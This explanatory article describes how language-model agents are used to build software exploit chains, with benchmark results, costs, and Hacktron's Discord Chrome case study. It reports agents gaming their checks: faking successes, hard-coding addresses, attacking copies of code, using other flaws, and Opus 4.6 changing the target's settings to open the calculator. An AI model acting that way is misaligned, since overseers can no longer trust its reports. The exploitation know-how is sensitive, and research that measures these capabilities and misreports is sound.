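# How security researchers use language models to build exploit chains

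## What an exploit chain is and where a language model fits in

An exploit chain is a series of attacks on software in which each attack supplies what the next one needs. Security researchers build chains to test whether an attacker could take over a browser, phone or server, and to prove the danger to the company that can fix it. Criminals and spies build them to break in. A chain against well-defended software used to take skilled people weeks or months. In 2026, language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, did a large part of that work in several well-documented projects.

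A vulnerability, also called a flaw or bug, is a mistake in software that lets someone do what the software should prevent. An exploit is a program or an input that uses a vulnerability to gain a capability on the target, such as reading a file or running a command. A vulnerability is a zero-day while the software's maker has no fix for it, usually because the maker does not know about it. It becomes an n-day once it is public and a fix exists, and it remains dangerous on any system without the fix. Most public flaws have a number in a shared catalogue called CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures). Many companies run a bug bounty, a standing offer to pay outsiders who report flaws in their products.

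### Why one flaw is seldom enough

Software makers expect some of their code to fail, so they put boundaries around the parts most exposed to outsiders. One such boundary is a sandbox, which confines a program so that an attacker who takes it over does not gain control of the machine. Browsers need more than one boundary because they run code from every site their users visit, and an attack on Google's Chrome through a web page has to cross them in order.

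The page contains a script, which V8, Chrome's script engine, turns into machine code while it runs. A bug in V8 can leave out a safety check that a particular script needs. An attacker who knows about the bug can write a script that reads and changes parts of V8's memory that scripts shouldn't be able to reach. A limited capability like this, gained from one flaw, is called a primitive. Such flaws are hard to eliminate because, as *The V8 Sandbox* by Google's V8 team explains, even a compiler written in a language that prevents memory errors can produce faulty machine code for the scripts it compiles.

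At this point the attacker controls only data inside the script engine. The engine's sandbox isolates that data from the rest of the process. References to memory outside the sandbox go through a protected table, and references within it cannot encode an outside address. The attacker therefore needs another flaw, typically in outside code that uses a number from inside the sandbox without checking it. That flaw gives the attacker access to the whole process's memory, which lets them run machine code of their choosing in that process.

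This process, the renderer, handles the contents of web pages, and Chrome gives it so few rights that it cannot open the user's documents or install a program. To escape the sandbox, the attacker uses the renderer to attack a more privileged part of the browser or the operating system. If the attack succeeds, the attacker's code runs outside every sandbox. Researchers call a chain that gets this far from untrusted input, such as a web page, a full chain. They usually demonstrate it with a harmless proof of concept, such as opening the calculator.

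*The V8 Heap Sandbox* (Groß, 2024), a talk from Google's V8 security team, gives this sequence as the typical flow of an attack, and real attacks fit it. According to the V8 team, every Chrome exploit that defenders caught in use from 2021 to 2023 began with memory corruption in a renderer, and 60% of those flaws were in V8. In May 2024 Google fixed two flaws that attackers were using together. *Google Chrome "actively exploited" bug chain on Viz & v8-wasm (May 2024)* (Esage, 2024) describes how attackers used one to take over the renderer through V8 and the other to escape the browser's sandbox. V8's own sandbox was still new that spring, and the V8 team compared Chrome 123 to a beta release of it. As V8's sandbox gets stronger, a full chain requires three flaws instead of two.

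### The stages of a project

A language model by itself only produces text. It becomes an agent when it can run tools, read the results and decide its next step. The software around the model, called the harness, runs the commands that the model writes, returns the output, stores notes and checks results. Providers bill for model use by the token, a unit of text about three quarters of an English word long.

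Before 2025, people did nearly all the work of building exploit chains. Hawkes (2019), in *Make 0day Hard*, listed vulnerability research, exploit development, methodology and technical writing among the work of Project Zero, Google's team that looks for zero-day vulnerabilities. Language model agents now do part of the work at every stage, though a person usually still chooses the product and is responsible for the report.

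| Stage | A person before 2025 | An agent now |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target | Weighed the value of a target against the months it might take | Maps the code that outsiders can reach, within a product that a person has named |
| Searching for flaws | Read source code, took compiled programs apart, ran fuzzers (tools that feed a program odd inputs until it fails) | Reads code in bulk, compares versions before and after a fix, runs fuzzers too |
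| Reproducing | Wrote an input that made the program fail in the suspected place | Writes and runs candidate inputs until one works |
| Building a primitive | Worked in a debugger to turn the failure into controlled access | Repeats a cycle of writing, running and debugging |
| Joining the parts | Fitted the output of each exploit to the needs of the next | Tests the parts alone, then together |
| Making it reliable | Ran the chain many times, on several machines and versions | Runs it on fresh copies of the target and repairs what fails |
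| Reporting | Wrote to the maker and kept the details private until a fix or an agreed date | Drafts the report and the proof of concept for a person to check |

Some of these stages are much harder than others. In *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared how often agents could reproduce a flaw with how often they could build a primitive from it. They gave agents descriptions and fixes for 40 known flaws in the Linux and Windows kernels, the cores of those operating systems. On 25 Linux tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 made the kernel fail in 21 and gained the required primitive in 14, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 managed 17 failures and 5 primitives. When the agents also received someone else's demonstration of the flaw, Opus 4.6 gained the primitive in 23 of the 25 Linux tasks. On Windows, where the agents had no source code, the demonstrations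 raised its count from 1 of 20 to 8 of 20. The Windows tasks also required a different primitive, so the figures cannot show which system is harder to attack.

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) divides the exploitation of 41 known V8 flaws into 16 steps that a program can check. The first step is an input that merely runs the faulty code. Later steps include a visible failure, primitives inside the engine's sandbox, and access to the memory outside it. The last step is running the attacker's own code. Each step has a practical meaning. For example, learning where something sits in memory defeats a defence that shuffles the memory layout on every run. Without that knowledge, an attacker who can write anywhere does not know where to write.

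In May 2026 tests on the 41 V8 flaws, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made the engine fail on 27, built a primitive inside its sandbox on 13, escaped that sandbox on 2 and, with a plain harness, ran its own code on none. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the public, reached the same four stages on 37, 35, 21 and 18 flaws. Newer models have since beaten these scores. Mythos Preview's largest drop, from 35 to 21, came at escaping the engine's sandbox. GPT-5.5 had already dropped from 27 to 13 between causing a failure and building a primitive, and it then failed to escape the sandbox on 11 of those 13. The flaws were hard to exploit, and Google offers $10,000 for the first working exploit against each one. Mythos Preview cost an average of $204 per attempt. The agents were given the fixes, so the test didn't measure their ability to find flaws. V8 also ran without a browser around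 it, so they didn't have to escape the process sandbox.

### Why a chain fails more often than its parts

In an invented example, a team has a 0.8 chance of getting into the script engine's memory. If that works, it has a 0.7 chance of escaping the engine's sandbox, and after that a 0.5 chance of escaping the process sandbox. The chance of completing the full chain is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.28, so the project fails 72% of the time even though each stage has at least an even chance of success.

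Suppose the team finds a second way out of the process sandbox that works independently of the first and also has a 0.5 chance of success. The chance that at least one of them works is 0.75, which raises the chance of the whole chain working to 0.42. Raising the best stage from 0.8 to 0.9 instead would bring it only to 0.315. Spare flaws therefore help most at the weakest stage. They have to be different flaws, or at least different methods, because repeated attempts don't help if a flaw cannot yield the capability at all.

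Testing each stage also prevents wasted work. Suppose the process sandbox takes ten days of work. A team that tests each stage starts on the sandbox only in the 56% of projects where both earlier stages actually worked, and spends 20 days on it for every chain it finishes. A team that accepts an agent's claims of success without testing them starts on the sandbox in every project, and spends about 36 days on it per finished chain. The extra days go into building on exploits that never worked.

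Success rates multiply in the same way in the ExploitBench results. Over the 41 flaws, Mythos Preview moved from one level to the next at rates of 90%, 95%, 60% and 86%, which multiply to 44%. Its weakest step was escaping the engine's sandbox, which it did for 21 of the 35 flaws where it had a primitive inside (60%). Lee and Brumley put the rate for this step at essentially 1, but that holds only for the 21 flaws where the model did get out.

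Each added defence lowers the chance that the whole chain works. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 898 tasks built on real flaws in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel. The agents had two hours for each task, with the standard defences switched off. Mythos Preview solved 157 and GPT-5.5 solved 120. When the researchers repeated the successful tasks with the defences on, most of the attacks failed, but Mythos Preview still solved 45 and GPT-5.5 solved 21.

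### Why the work suits agents, and how long runs go wrong

An agent can learn from its mistakes only if it finds out about them. In exploit work, a program can check each attempt without human judgment, for example by testing whether the exploit opened the calculator. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Project Zero, listed "perfect verification" among their principles for testing models on security work, along with access to a debugger. Heelan, in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, calls exploit development the ideal case for industrialisation, because a test environment is easy to set up and a check can be fast and accurate. Under those conditions, a capable model can make more progress when more money is spent on tokens, because it gets more attempts and the check discards the failures. The essay *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* also argues that exploit developers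 build on documented classes of bug and documented ways of using them, which a model has learned before it starts a task.

The check has to be strict because agents produce fake successes. Jang and colleagues therefore chose a new address and a new value for each Windows task, and counted an attempt as successful only if it wrote that value to that address, regardless of what the agent claimed. Lee and Brumley ran each submission three times with a different memory layout each time. They later found 429 submissions with a hard-coded memory address, which might have looked successful in a single run but received no credit after three.

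An agent can break into a target without using the flaw it was asked to exploit. Wang and colleagues hid a secret string in each target where only unauthorised code could read it. Mythos Preview captured 226 of these strings, but only 157 through the assigned flaw; GPT-5.5 captured 210, with 120 through the assigned flaw. In most of the other cases, the agent had found a stronger flaw nearby and used that instead. This would suit an attacker, but a researcher who wants to know whether one particular flaw is dangerous learns nothing about it, so Wang and colleagues had another agent read the log of every apparent success.

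A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and a project of several days overflows that window many times. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* describes steady progress across many windows as an unsolved problem. ericfode's summary, *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, lists failures seen in practice: each session starts without memory of the last one, an agent in a later session sees half-finished work and declares the project complete, and agents mark parts as done without testing them from end to end. In an exploit chain, an untested part like this is the kind of false link that adds days of work.

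Agents can also get stuck on one approach. Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, saw theirs keep trying variants of one type of attack without turning to another. Other agents stop early. Wang and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7 often did so after judging a flaw unusable. It spent an average of 14 minutes on each ExploitGym task and solved 7, while the older Opus 4.6 spent 67 minutes and solved 15. Some of Opus 4.7's judgements may have been right, since nobody knows how many of the 898 tasks have a solution. More time alone is not always enough. With six hours per task, Opus 4.6 gained almost nothing after the first 30 minutes, whereas Mythos Preview kept finding exploits well past the second hour.

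A good harness can fix part of this, but the fix has to suit the model. On Jang and colleagues' Linux tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6, given a demonstration, solved 19 of 25 in one harness and 10 in another. When Lee and Brumley added automatic reminders to keep going and to test partial results, GPT-5.5 built engine primitives on 22 flaws instead of 13, but Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 16 to 8, and many more of its runs broke off on technical errors. Fixes can also become outdated, because they assume a weakness that a better model may not have. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* gives the example of resets that Anthropic added to its harness because Claude Sonnet 4.5 hurried to finish as its context window filled.

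### History: 2024 to 2026

In April 2024 Fang and colleagues, at the University of Illinois, gave ten models 15 known flaws, mostly in web software, and a harness of 91 lines of code. GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 within five tries, although only 40% of single tries succeeded, at an average cost of $3.52 a run. The other nine models exploited none, and GPT-4 exploited only one without the CVE descriptions. Rohlf (2024), in *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, rejected the conclusion. The agent could search the web, and the official database entries linked to existing exploits, as The Stack reported, so GPT-4 may have been combining other people's code. Fang and colleagues had pointed out that 11 of the flaws were newer than GPT-4's training data, so it could not have recalled them, but it could still have found exploits online. In a follow-up, according to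 *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), teams of agents exploited unpublished flaws. By the summer of 2025, AI systems were finding flaws in large numbers. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) reports that XBOW topped the US ranking of HackerOne, a marketplace for bug bounties, after submitting more than 1,000 reports, and that seven teams in a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA found 54 flaws in four hours of computing. Exploit development lagged behind. When the security firm Forescout tested 50 models that year, 93% failed at it. Black Hat Middle East and Africa's *Have AI agents moved from assistants to autonomous hackers?* reports that half of the models in Forescout's 2026 test built a simple exploit on their own. In December 2025, in Axios' *AI models are perfecting their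 hacking skills* (2025), the testing company Irregular described growing evidence that models were getting better at building exploits and chaining flaws, after struggling with basic logic 18 months earlier. In 2026 XBOW used agents to build a full Chrome exploit chain in six days.

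## Controlled tests: QuickJS and Firefox

In a controlled test of exploit writing, researchers give a model a known flaw, set the target version, the defences and the budget, and count the working exploits the model produces. These tests skip the search for flaws, and most stop well short of a full chain, but they let researchers compare models or sets of defences.

### QuickJS: one flaw, six scenarios

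In January 2026 the security researcher Sean Heelan published a test on QuickJS, a small interpreter for JavaScript, the language of web page scripts. Heelan had used an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to find a zero-day in QuickJS. According to *Anamnesis*, the repository that holds the study's code, he then gave agents built on Opus 4.5 and on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 a bug report and an input that triggered the flaw. The agents had no public exploit to recall, so they had to work from the source code, a debugger and trial and error. Both turned the flaw into a primitive for reading and changing any memory in the QuickJS process.

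The six scenarios differed in their defences and in the goal, which might be to start a command shell, write a file or connect back to an attacker's server. Some added constraints, such as an unknown state of memory at the start. The agents produced more than 40 distinct exploits. GPT-5.2 solved all six scenarios and Opus 4.5 solved four. Each agent had ten runs of up to 30 million tokens, and a full run with Opus 4.5 cost about $30. Most of the scenarios took less than an hour.

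In the hardest scenario, GPT-5.2 had to write specified text to a specified location on disk, using a version of QuickJS from which Heelan had removed every function for reaching files or the operating system. A filter stopped the process from starting a shell. The memory layout changed on every run, data in memory could not run as code, and the program's table for finding library functions was read-only. The system also checked the destinations of the program's calls and kept a hardware-protected copy of its return addresses. GPT-5.2 got past these protections by chaining seven function calls. The run used 50 million tokens, took just over three hours and cost about $50. Heelan ran four agents in parallel, so the total cost was closer to $150.

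All the exploits got past defences through gaps that human exploit developers already know and use. The solution to the hardest scenario was new to Heelan, who suspects that some professionals know it but have never written it down. Others can check the work because Heelan published the code, the raw data and a technical account. heise online's *AI and Security* contrasts this openness with "Trust me, bro" reports about AI attacks.

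### Heelan's argument about tokens

Heelan generalizes from this small target, concluding that the number of tokens a state or criminal group can process over time will soon limit how many exploits it can develop, and that the number of hackers it employs will matter less.

The argument depends on exploits being quick to check automatically, and on an agent that can search for a solution alone and has enough basic competence to use extra tokens to explore new approaches. The QuickJS agents seemed to have that competence. As the tasks got harder, Heelan could keep getting solutions by using more tokens, and the models had still not failed when the budget ran out. OpenAI had described a similar pattern in its bug-finding project Aardvark, which found more and better bugs when it used more tokens.

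Heelan acknowledges that QuickJS is an easier target than the JavaScript engines in Chrome and Firefox. It has about a tenth as much code and is at least ten times simpler. Nobody can be sure that the result holds for harder targets until somebody uses the tokens needed to test one.

The argument also covers only work that an attacker can do offline. A team can develop an exploit against its own copy of the target, where a thousand failed attempts use up only tokens. An intruder moving through a company's network can't experiment as freely, because one wrong step can alert the defenders and end the operation. Heelan says the experiments provide less information about that kind of work, and suggests looking for an early sign in a similar job, keeping large online services running. Engineers who do that job also have to avoid irreversible mistakes, such as deleting a live database. If companies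 start selling agents that do it with general-purpose models, the same models can probably do more of an intruder's work too.

Heelan ended by asking the AI companies to run their models against Firefox or the Linux kernel and publish how many tokens the models used and how many exploits they produced, even if there were none.

### Firefox: two exploits, then 181

Seven weeks later Anthropic published a modest version of that experiment in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had used Claude Opus 4.6 to find flaws in Firefox, and they then asked the model to exploit them. They ran the test several hundred times from different starting points and spent about $4,000. Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit in two cases.

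The target was Firefox's JavaScript engine, running in a cut-down command-line program instead of the browser. According to a second post, *Reverse engineering Claude's CVE-2026-2796 exploit* (2026), by Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, an exploit succeeded if it ran in a freshly downloaded copy of the program on a separate system, read a secret file there, and wrote a second file with the same contents. Scripts in that program normally can't access files, so doing both showed that the exploit had gained access to the machine beyond what a script is allowed.

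One of the two exploits used a flaw that let a script pass data of one type to code that treated it as another. Opus 4.6 used this flaw to read and write the engine's memory, and then to take control of the process. Ben Asher and colleagues analyzed the exploit afterwards to confirm that it was real. They suspect that this flaw was easier to exploit than the others because it didn't require carefully arranging memory or finding a second flaw. Five other Claude models, including Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6, failed the same test.

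The most important missing defence was the process sandbox. In the real browser, it would still have confined an attacker who used either exploit, so Opus 4.6 wrote only one part of a chain.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, April 2026) reported the same experiment with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected partners. The model wrote a working exploit 181 times. In 29 other cases it gained control of the processor's registers, which hold the values a program is working on, but did not finish an exploit. The tests again ran without the sandbox and Firefox's other outer defences.

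Both figures come from tests with the same target, goal and missing defences, so comparing them fairly shows which model did better. The ratio of ninety to one is less certain, because Carlini and colleagues do not give the number of attempts for Mythos Preview. If it had about 350 attempts, as Opus 4.6 did, its 181 successes would be a rate of 52%, against 0.6% for Opus 4.6. Even if it had ten times as many attempts, its rate would be 5%, about nine times that of the older model, so the number of attempts alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

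The set-up also changed between the two tests. Opus 4.6 had worked with a variety of hints while the researchers were still repairing their checking program. *Firefox 147*, a set of notes on the later test, describes a structured evaluation in which the model receives 50 categories of crash in a fixed environment. The figure of 181 counts successful runs. With only 50 categories, many of those runs must have exploited the same flaws, so the total can't be used to work out how many different flaws Mythos Preview could exploit.

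Other tests better show the size of the jump. In ExploitGym's V8 tasks, which also ran a script engine without a browser, Wang and colleagues found that Opus 4.6 succeeded on 2 of 185 and Mythos Preview on 38, although Mythos Preview had slightly different instructions. Carlini and colleagues also ran both models once on each of about 7,000 entry points in open-source programs and graded the worst crash from one to five, where five means full control over what the program executes next. Opus 4.6's highest grade was a three, which it reached once, while Mythos Preview reached five on ten programs.

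This complicates Heelan's argument. Several hundred runs of Opus 4.6 produced two exploits, and a better model did what more runs had not. Lee and Brumley saw the same pattern in ExploitBench, where each run could last 300 turns. The weaker models' failed runs did not cluster at that limit, and many stalled with plenty of budget left. Spending more tokens seems to produce exploits only once a model is good enough for the target, and harder targets need better models. Heelan's condition of basic competence allows for this, but access to the best model can then matter as much as money, and money does not always buy that access. Wang and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 under a programme for approved researchers. When they switched OpenAI's ordinary safety filters back on, the filters blocked every attempt, 88% of them before the agent had used any tools.

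### Exploits that only look real

In the Firefox test, Ben Asher and colleagues had to strengthen their checking program several times because Opus 4.6 kept finding ways to satisfy it without writing an exploit.

Fakes of this kind waste other people's time. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) points out that anyone can easily ask a model for a "problem" in some code, but the code's maintainers must do a lot of work to deal with a report that looks right but is wrong. The security firm VulnCheck describes AI-generated exploit collections on the code-sharing site GitHub that mostly pad out the public description of a flaw.

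Gezgin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *PoC-Gym*, first titled *I Can't Believe It's Not a Valid Exploit*, measured how common false success is. They asked three models from 2025 (Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and gpt-oss-20b, a small model that OpenAI lets anyone download) to write a small program to exploit each of 20 known flaws in Java projects. A program passed the first check if it finished without an error and printed a success message. The models were told to have the program print that message only after it had confirmed the expected effect. Gezgin and colleagues then recorded which parts of the project had run and checked whether they included the flawed code.

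Of 338 runs, 116 passed the first check, but only 65 of those reached the flawed code. The other 51, or 44% of the passing runs, were false successes. The true share may be higher, since a program can run the flawed code without exploiting it.

Half of the experiment used a stricter first check. The agents also received a likely route from an attacker's input to a dangerous operation, and their program had to reach the end of that route to pass. Without this requirement, the three models together appeared to succeed on 52 of 60 combinations of model and flaw, and 22 of those successes reached the flawed code. With it, they appeared to succeed on 31, and 21 of those reached the flawed code. The stricter check thus removed many false successes and almost no real ones, though the agents had also received up to five routes per flaw and a separate run for each.

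Without the route requirement, gpt-oss-20b had the most apparent successes of the three models, 18 of 20, but only 5 of these reached the flaw, the fewest of the three. Ranking the models by apparent success would have put the weakest one first.

Some of the fake demonstrations already contained the result they were meant to produce. One ran its own imitation of a software component instead of the project's code. Another rebuilt the flawed code and attacked the copy instead of the real code. A third printed a success message even after its own test had failed, with a comment saying that getting this far was enough to count as success. In one task, the agent was supposed to inject a command into a library that runs commands, but it asked the library to run the command, which any user is allowed to do. With another flaw, an agent stopped reasoning about it and called every function with a promising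 name, hoping to find one that malfunctioned.

Some attempts failed because the agent was given a description of the flaw that was too general, or a suggested route that had nothing to do with the flaw. In these cases, the agent followed its instructions but exploited nothing.

### What a sound check must verify

Many of these fakes passed because the agent wrote both the exploit and its test. A sound check therefore needs an effect a separate program can observe. In some of Heelan's scenarios, that program waited for a network connection from a shell that the exploit had started. QuickJS cannot normally open connections or start other programs, so a connection was good evidence that the exploit worked. The secret file in the Firefox test provided similar evidence and also ruled out an exploit that merely wrote a plausible answer.

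The ExploitGym results showed that an effect alone does not identify its cause. *PoCGen* (2025), which describes a system for exploiting flaws in JavaScript packages, calls passing a check for the effect necessary but not sufficient. *Ulysses* (2026), which covers exploits for web applications, calls its own check "mechanism blind".

A simple remedy is to run the exploit on both the vulnerable version and the fixed one. *BountyBench* (2025), a benchmark based on bug bounties, requires it to work on the first and fail on the second. This catches agents that attacked their own copy of the code, since the copy behaves the same way in both runs. It also catches exploits for other flaws, unless the fix closed those too. A zero-day has no fixed version to compare with, but the comparison matters less when agents search an application freely, as in *Ulysses*, because any genuine exploit counts as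 a discovery.

Researchers also need to check the conditions under which an exploit works. *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (2025) describes a second agent that reads the record of each attempt and rejects exploits that tamper with the target's set-up or rely on assumptions that would fail in practice. *Antiproof* (2026) distinguishes a proof of vulnerability, which shows in isolation that a program breaks a security rule, from a proof of exploitability, which shows what an attacker gains in a real deployment. A crash in a test program may not be exploitable in practice, because it requires privileges that no attacker has or because another defence stops the attack.

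| False success | Check that exposes it |
|---|---|
| The exploit prints a success message whatever happens | A separate program looks for the effect |
| The exploit writes the expected evidence itself | The evidence includes a new secret that only a real attack can reach |
| The exploit attacks its own copy of the flawed code | The exploit must fail on the fixed version |
| The exploit uses a different flaw | The exploit must fail on the fixed version, and someone reads the record |
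| The agent has altered the target | The exploit runs on a clean copy elsewhere |
| The exploit depends on memory addresses from one run | The check repeats the attack with a new memory layout |

Agents can do some of the work of checking whether an exploit used the assigned flaw. Wang and colleagues compared two judging agents with human experts on 58 successful attacks. The judge built on GPT-5.5 agreed with the experts on all 58. The judge built on Opus 4.6 agreed on 56, and in the other two cases it accepted an exploit that used a different flaw. Only the Opus 4.6 judge checked Mythos Preview's runs, so a few of the model's 157 successes may have used other flaws.

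### Newer benchmarks and what they omit

Older security benchmarks had become too easy to separate the best models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI capabilities, says many early comparisons of GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview used tests on which both scored near the maximum. ExploitGym and ExploitBench showed the difference in exploit writing. For ExploitBench, Anthropic ran the Claude models itself and gave the results and transcripts to Lee and Brumley, who verified them.

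The published figures also make it possible to estimate what a working exploit costs once the failed attempts are on the bill.

| Test | Model | Working exploits | Approximate cost per working exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox engine, no sandbox | Opus 4.6 | 2 in about 350 runs | $2,000 |
| ExploitGym, defences off | Opus 4.6 | 15 of 898 tasks | $1,300 |
| ExploitGym, defences off | GPT-5.4 | 54 of 898 tasks | $420 |
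| ExploitGym, defences off | GPT-5.5 | 120 of 898 tasks | $260 |
| ExploitBench, engine sandbox on | GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's own harness | 1 of 41 flaws | $1,200 |
| ExploitBench, engine sandbox on | Mythos Preview | 18 of 41 flaws | $1,400 |

GPT-5.5's cost per exploit is almost five times higher in ExploitBench than in ExploitGym, partly because V8 with its sandbox on is a harder target than many of the ExploitGym programs. The successful ExploitBench run cost only $17.80, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed, so a budget has to cover the other runs too.

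A model's rank depends on the target. Mythos Preview beat GPT-5.5 on ordinary programs and V8, but GPT-5.5 solved 22 Linux kernel tasks to Mythos Preview's 12. Wang and colleagues found that both models solved 91 tasks, while only Mythos Preview solved another 56 and only GPT-5.5 another 26. A team with access to several models could therefore exploit more flaws than it could with any one of them.

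Some of the successes surprised specialists. Lee and Brumley report that Mythos Preview carried out an attack that Lee had discussed privately with the person who wrote an earlier exploit for the same flaw. The two had rejected it as too complex to work reliably. On the 18 V8 flaws where the model ran its own code, it typically succeeded in two of three attempts.

Small differences in these scores deserve little weight. The Decoder, citing ExploitBench's public leaderboard, reports that with occasional reminders, Mythos Preview reached the top level on 21 flaws and GPT-5.5 on two. Lee and Brumley report 16 and none for the same setup. They count only three of the five runs that each Claude model made per flaw, which may explain part of the gap.

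Later models score higher. LLM Stats, a site that collects benchmark results, lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 0.780 on ExploitBench, which is well ahead of Mythos Preview under either of two readings. The site describes the figure as the share of challenges in which the model captured the target, which would mean 32 of the 41 flaws. But the site's label, "Cap%", suggests the figure is the average share of the benchmark's 16 steps that the model completed. In that case, Fable 5 completed about 12.5 steps per flaw, compared with 9.6 for Mythos Preview without reminders.

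All of these tests leave out work that a long project requires. The model receives a flaw, so it doesn't have to choose among many suspicious places in the code or decide when to abandon one. It attacks a fixed version that it can study in detail. Lee and Brumley note that their benchmark doesn't measure whether an exploit still works when the attacker is unsure of the target's version, or whether anyone could turn it into a tool that evades security software and keeps its access. The browser tests also leave out the process sandbox.

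A full chain also takes far more computing. The security company Hacktron reports on its blog, *Security research & insights*, that a test of GPT-5.6 Sol Medium, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and Grok 4.5 on a Chrome exploit used 2.096 billion tokens, about 40 times as many as the hardest QuickJS run. Of the three models, only Sol Ultra completed the chain.

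## Hacktron: Discord in April 2026 and OpenAI in July 2026

Outside a benchmark, somebody has to find a usable flaw before a model can exploit it. Hacktron published two projects of this kind in 2026. In April, Mohan Pedhapati guided Claude Opus 4.6 in building a two-flaw exploit chain against the outdated copy of Chrome inside Discord, a chat app. Security Affairs' *AI Model Claude Opus turns bugs into exploits for just $2,283* identifies him as Hacktron's chief technology officer. In July, Pedhapati and two colleagues used newer Claude models to break into OpenAI's user forum and, from there, reached the accounts of OpenAI employees. The figures for hours and costs come from Hacktron, which sells AI security reviews.

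### The patch gap

Discord built its desktop app with Electron, a framework for writing desktop programs as web pages. Every Electron program includes its own copy of Chromium, the open-source browser project behind Chrome. When Google fixes a flaw in Chromium, Chrome updates itself, but the copy inside Discord stays vulnerable until the Electron project adopts the fix, Discord builds a new version of the app, and the user installs it. The patch gap is the time between the fix's publication and that installation.

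During the gap, attackers can learn from the fix. Chromium's source code is public, so anyone can compare the code before and after a fix to see what was wrong, sometimes before Google has shipped the corrected Chrome. Hacktron's researchers did this by hand in 2022, when they presented working exploits for Electron apps at the DEF CON security conference. In Hacktron's *I Let Claude Opus Write a Chrome Exploit* (2026), Pedhapati argues that models make this method much more dangerous. Developers could once hope that a security fix would go unnoticed among thousands of other changes, but a model can read them all.

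Pedhapati listed five Electron apps on one computer in April 2026, when the latest Chrome was version 147:

| App | Chrome version inside | Versions behind | Process sandbox | Flaws needed for a full chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | 146 | 1 | On | 3 |
| Notion | 144 | 3 | On | 3 |
| Cursor | 142 | 5 | On | 3 |
| Discord | 138 | 9 | Off in the main window | 2 |
| Slack | 132 | 15 | On | 3 |

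Pedhapati chose Discord because its main window had no process sandbox. An attacker who got out of V8's sandbox could run programs on the user's computer without needing the usual third flaw. The other four apps had not yet fixed some publicly known sandbox escapes, but Pedhapati had run out of patience for coaching the model through one.

To attack Discord's users with these two flaws, an attacker would also have needed to get a hostile script into Discord's own site, because that is the site the app's window shows. Pedhapati did not look for a way to do this.

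### A week with Claude Opus 4.6

Pedhapati first collected every catalogued flaw that Google fixed between Chrome 138 and Chrome 147, then asked Opus 4.6 to read the fixes and pick flaws that looked easy to exploit. This search used most of the project's tokens. Over 22 sessions, the model tried 27 approaches that failed, often because a flaw that looked promising turned out to be unusable.

Opus 4.6 failed to exploit two flaws that were known to be exploitable. Pedhapati knew how to exploit CVE-2025-12429, but the model could not work it out. Neither Pedhapati nor the model could exploit CVE-2026-3910, although attackers had already used it. These failures therefore show a limit of the model under this amount of supervision.

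Pedhapati then stopped letting the model choose and assigned it CVE-2026-5873, a V8 flaw reported to Google only on 25 March. The model's own exploration had shown that this flaw was workable, but the model had not recognised it as the easier option. Nobody had published an exploit for it. Opus 4.6 took about a day, working from the fix, to build a primitive for reading and writing memory inside V8's sandbox. This part of the exploit also worked in Pedhapati's everyday Chrome, because Pedhapati had not yet updated it.

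To escape V8's sandbox, Pedhapati picked a flaw from Chromium's public bug tracker. The researcher Seunghyun Lee had already reported the technique, so the model had to adapt it to its new primitive, which is easier than inventing one. After four days, the full chain opened the calculator. The run the model documented was on a Mac, in a test build of Chrome 138 with the process sandbox switched off to match Discord's main window.

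The project used 2.33 billion tokens in 1,765 requests and cost $2,283, nearly all of it for Opus 4.6. The average price was slightly less than a dollar per million tokens, which is low enough that most of the tokens were probably earlier parts of the conversation that the model reread, which providers bill at a discount.

Pedhapati also spent about 20 hours on the project and valued that time at $4,000, nearly twice what the model cost. This brings the total to $6,283. Pedhapati considers the project profitable even on the legitimate market, but the examples in the post don't establish this. Google's v8CTF programme pays $10,000 for a V8 exploit, but only against the latest version, and Google had already fixed the sandbox escape in this chain. Discord had paid Hacktron $5,000 for an earlier report, which is less than this project cost. Strangers had offered Hacktron ten times as much for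 that earlier work, so a criminal could more easily have made a profit.

### Twenty hours of supervision

Pedhapati, who communicated with the model only by text, noticed when it kept returning to the same ideas, closed sessions that were making no progress, and pointed it towards better flaws. Pedhapati also split the work between parallel sessions and set up a harness that checked results, gave the model the debugger's output and saved progress from one session to the next. Hacktron emphasises that Pedhapati did not operate the debugger, explain how V8 works or teach the model exploitation techniques.

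This understates the expertise that went into those 20 hours. In the same post, Pedhapati says that whenever the model got stuck on an unfamiliar part of the problem, it was necessary to study that part, find where the model had gone wrong and give it very specific directions. Pedhapati calls this one of the most time-consuming parts of the project. Someone with no experience of browser exploits could have sent as many messages, but would have struggled to tell a dead end from a hard problem.

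The model needed so much attention partly because it based exploits on guesses about where things were in memory, so Pedhapati kept telling it to read the code, look in the debugger and do its arithmetic in a program. As conversations got longer, it forgot which approaches had failed and tried them again. Once it was stuck, it rarely recovered without help.

Opus 4.6 also cheated at one point by switching on an Electron setting that lets a web page start other programs, then using it to open the calculator. Pedhapati noticed that the model had changed the target instead of exploiting it.

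### A working exploit with an unreliable explanation

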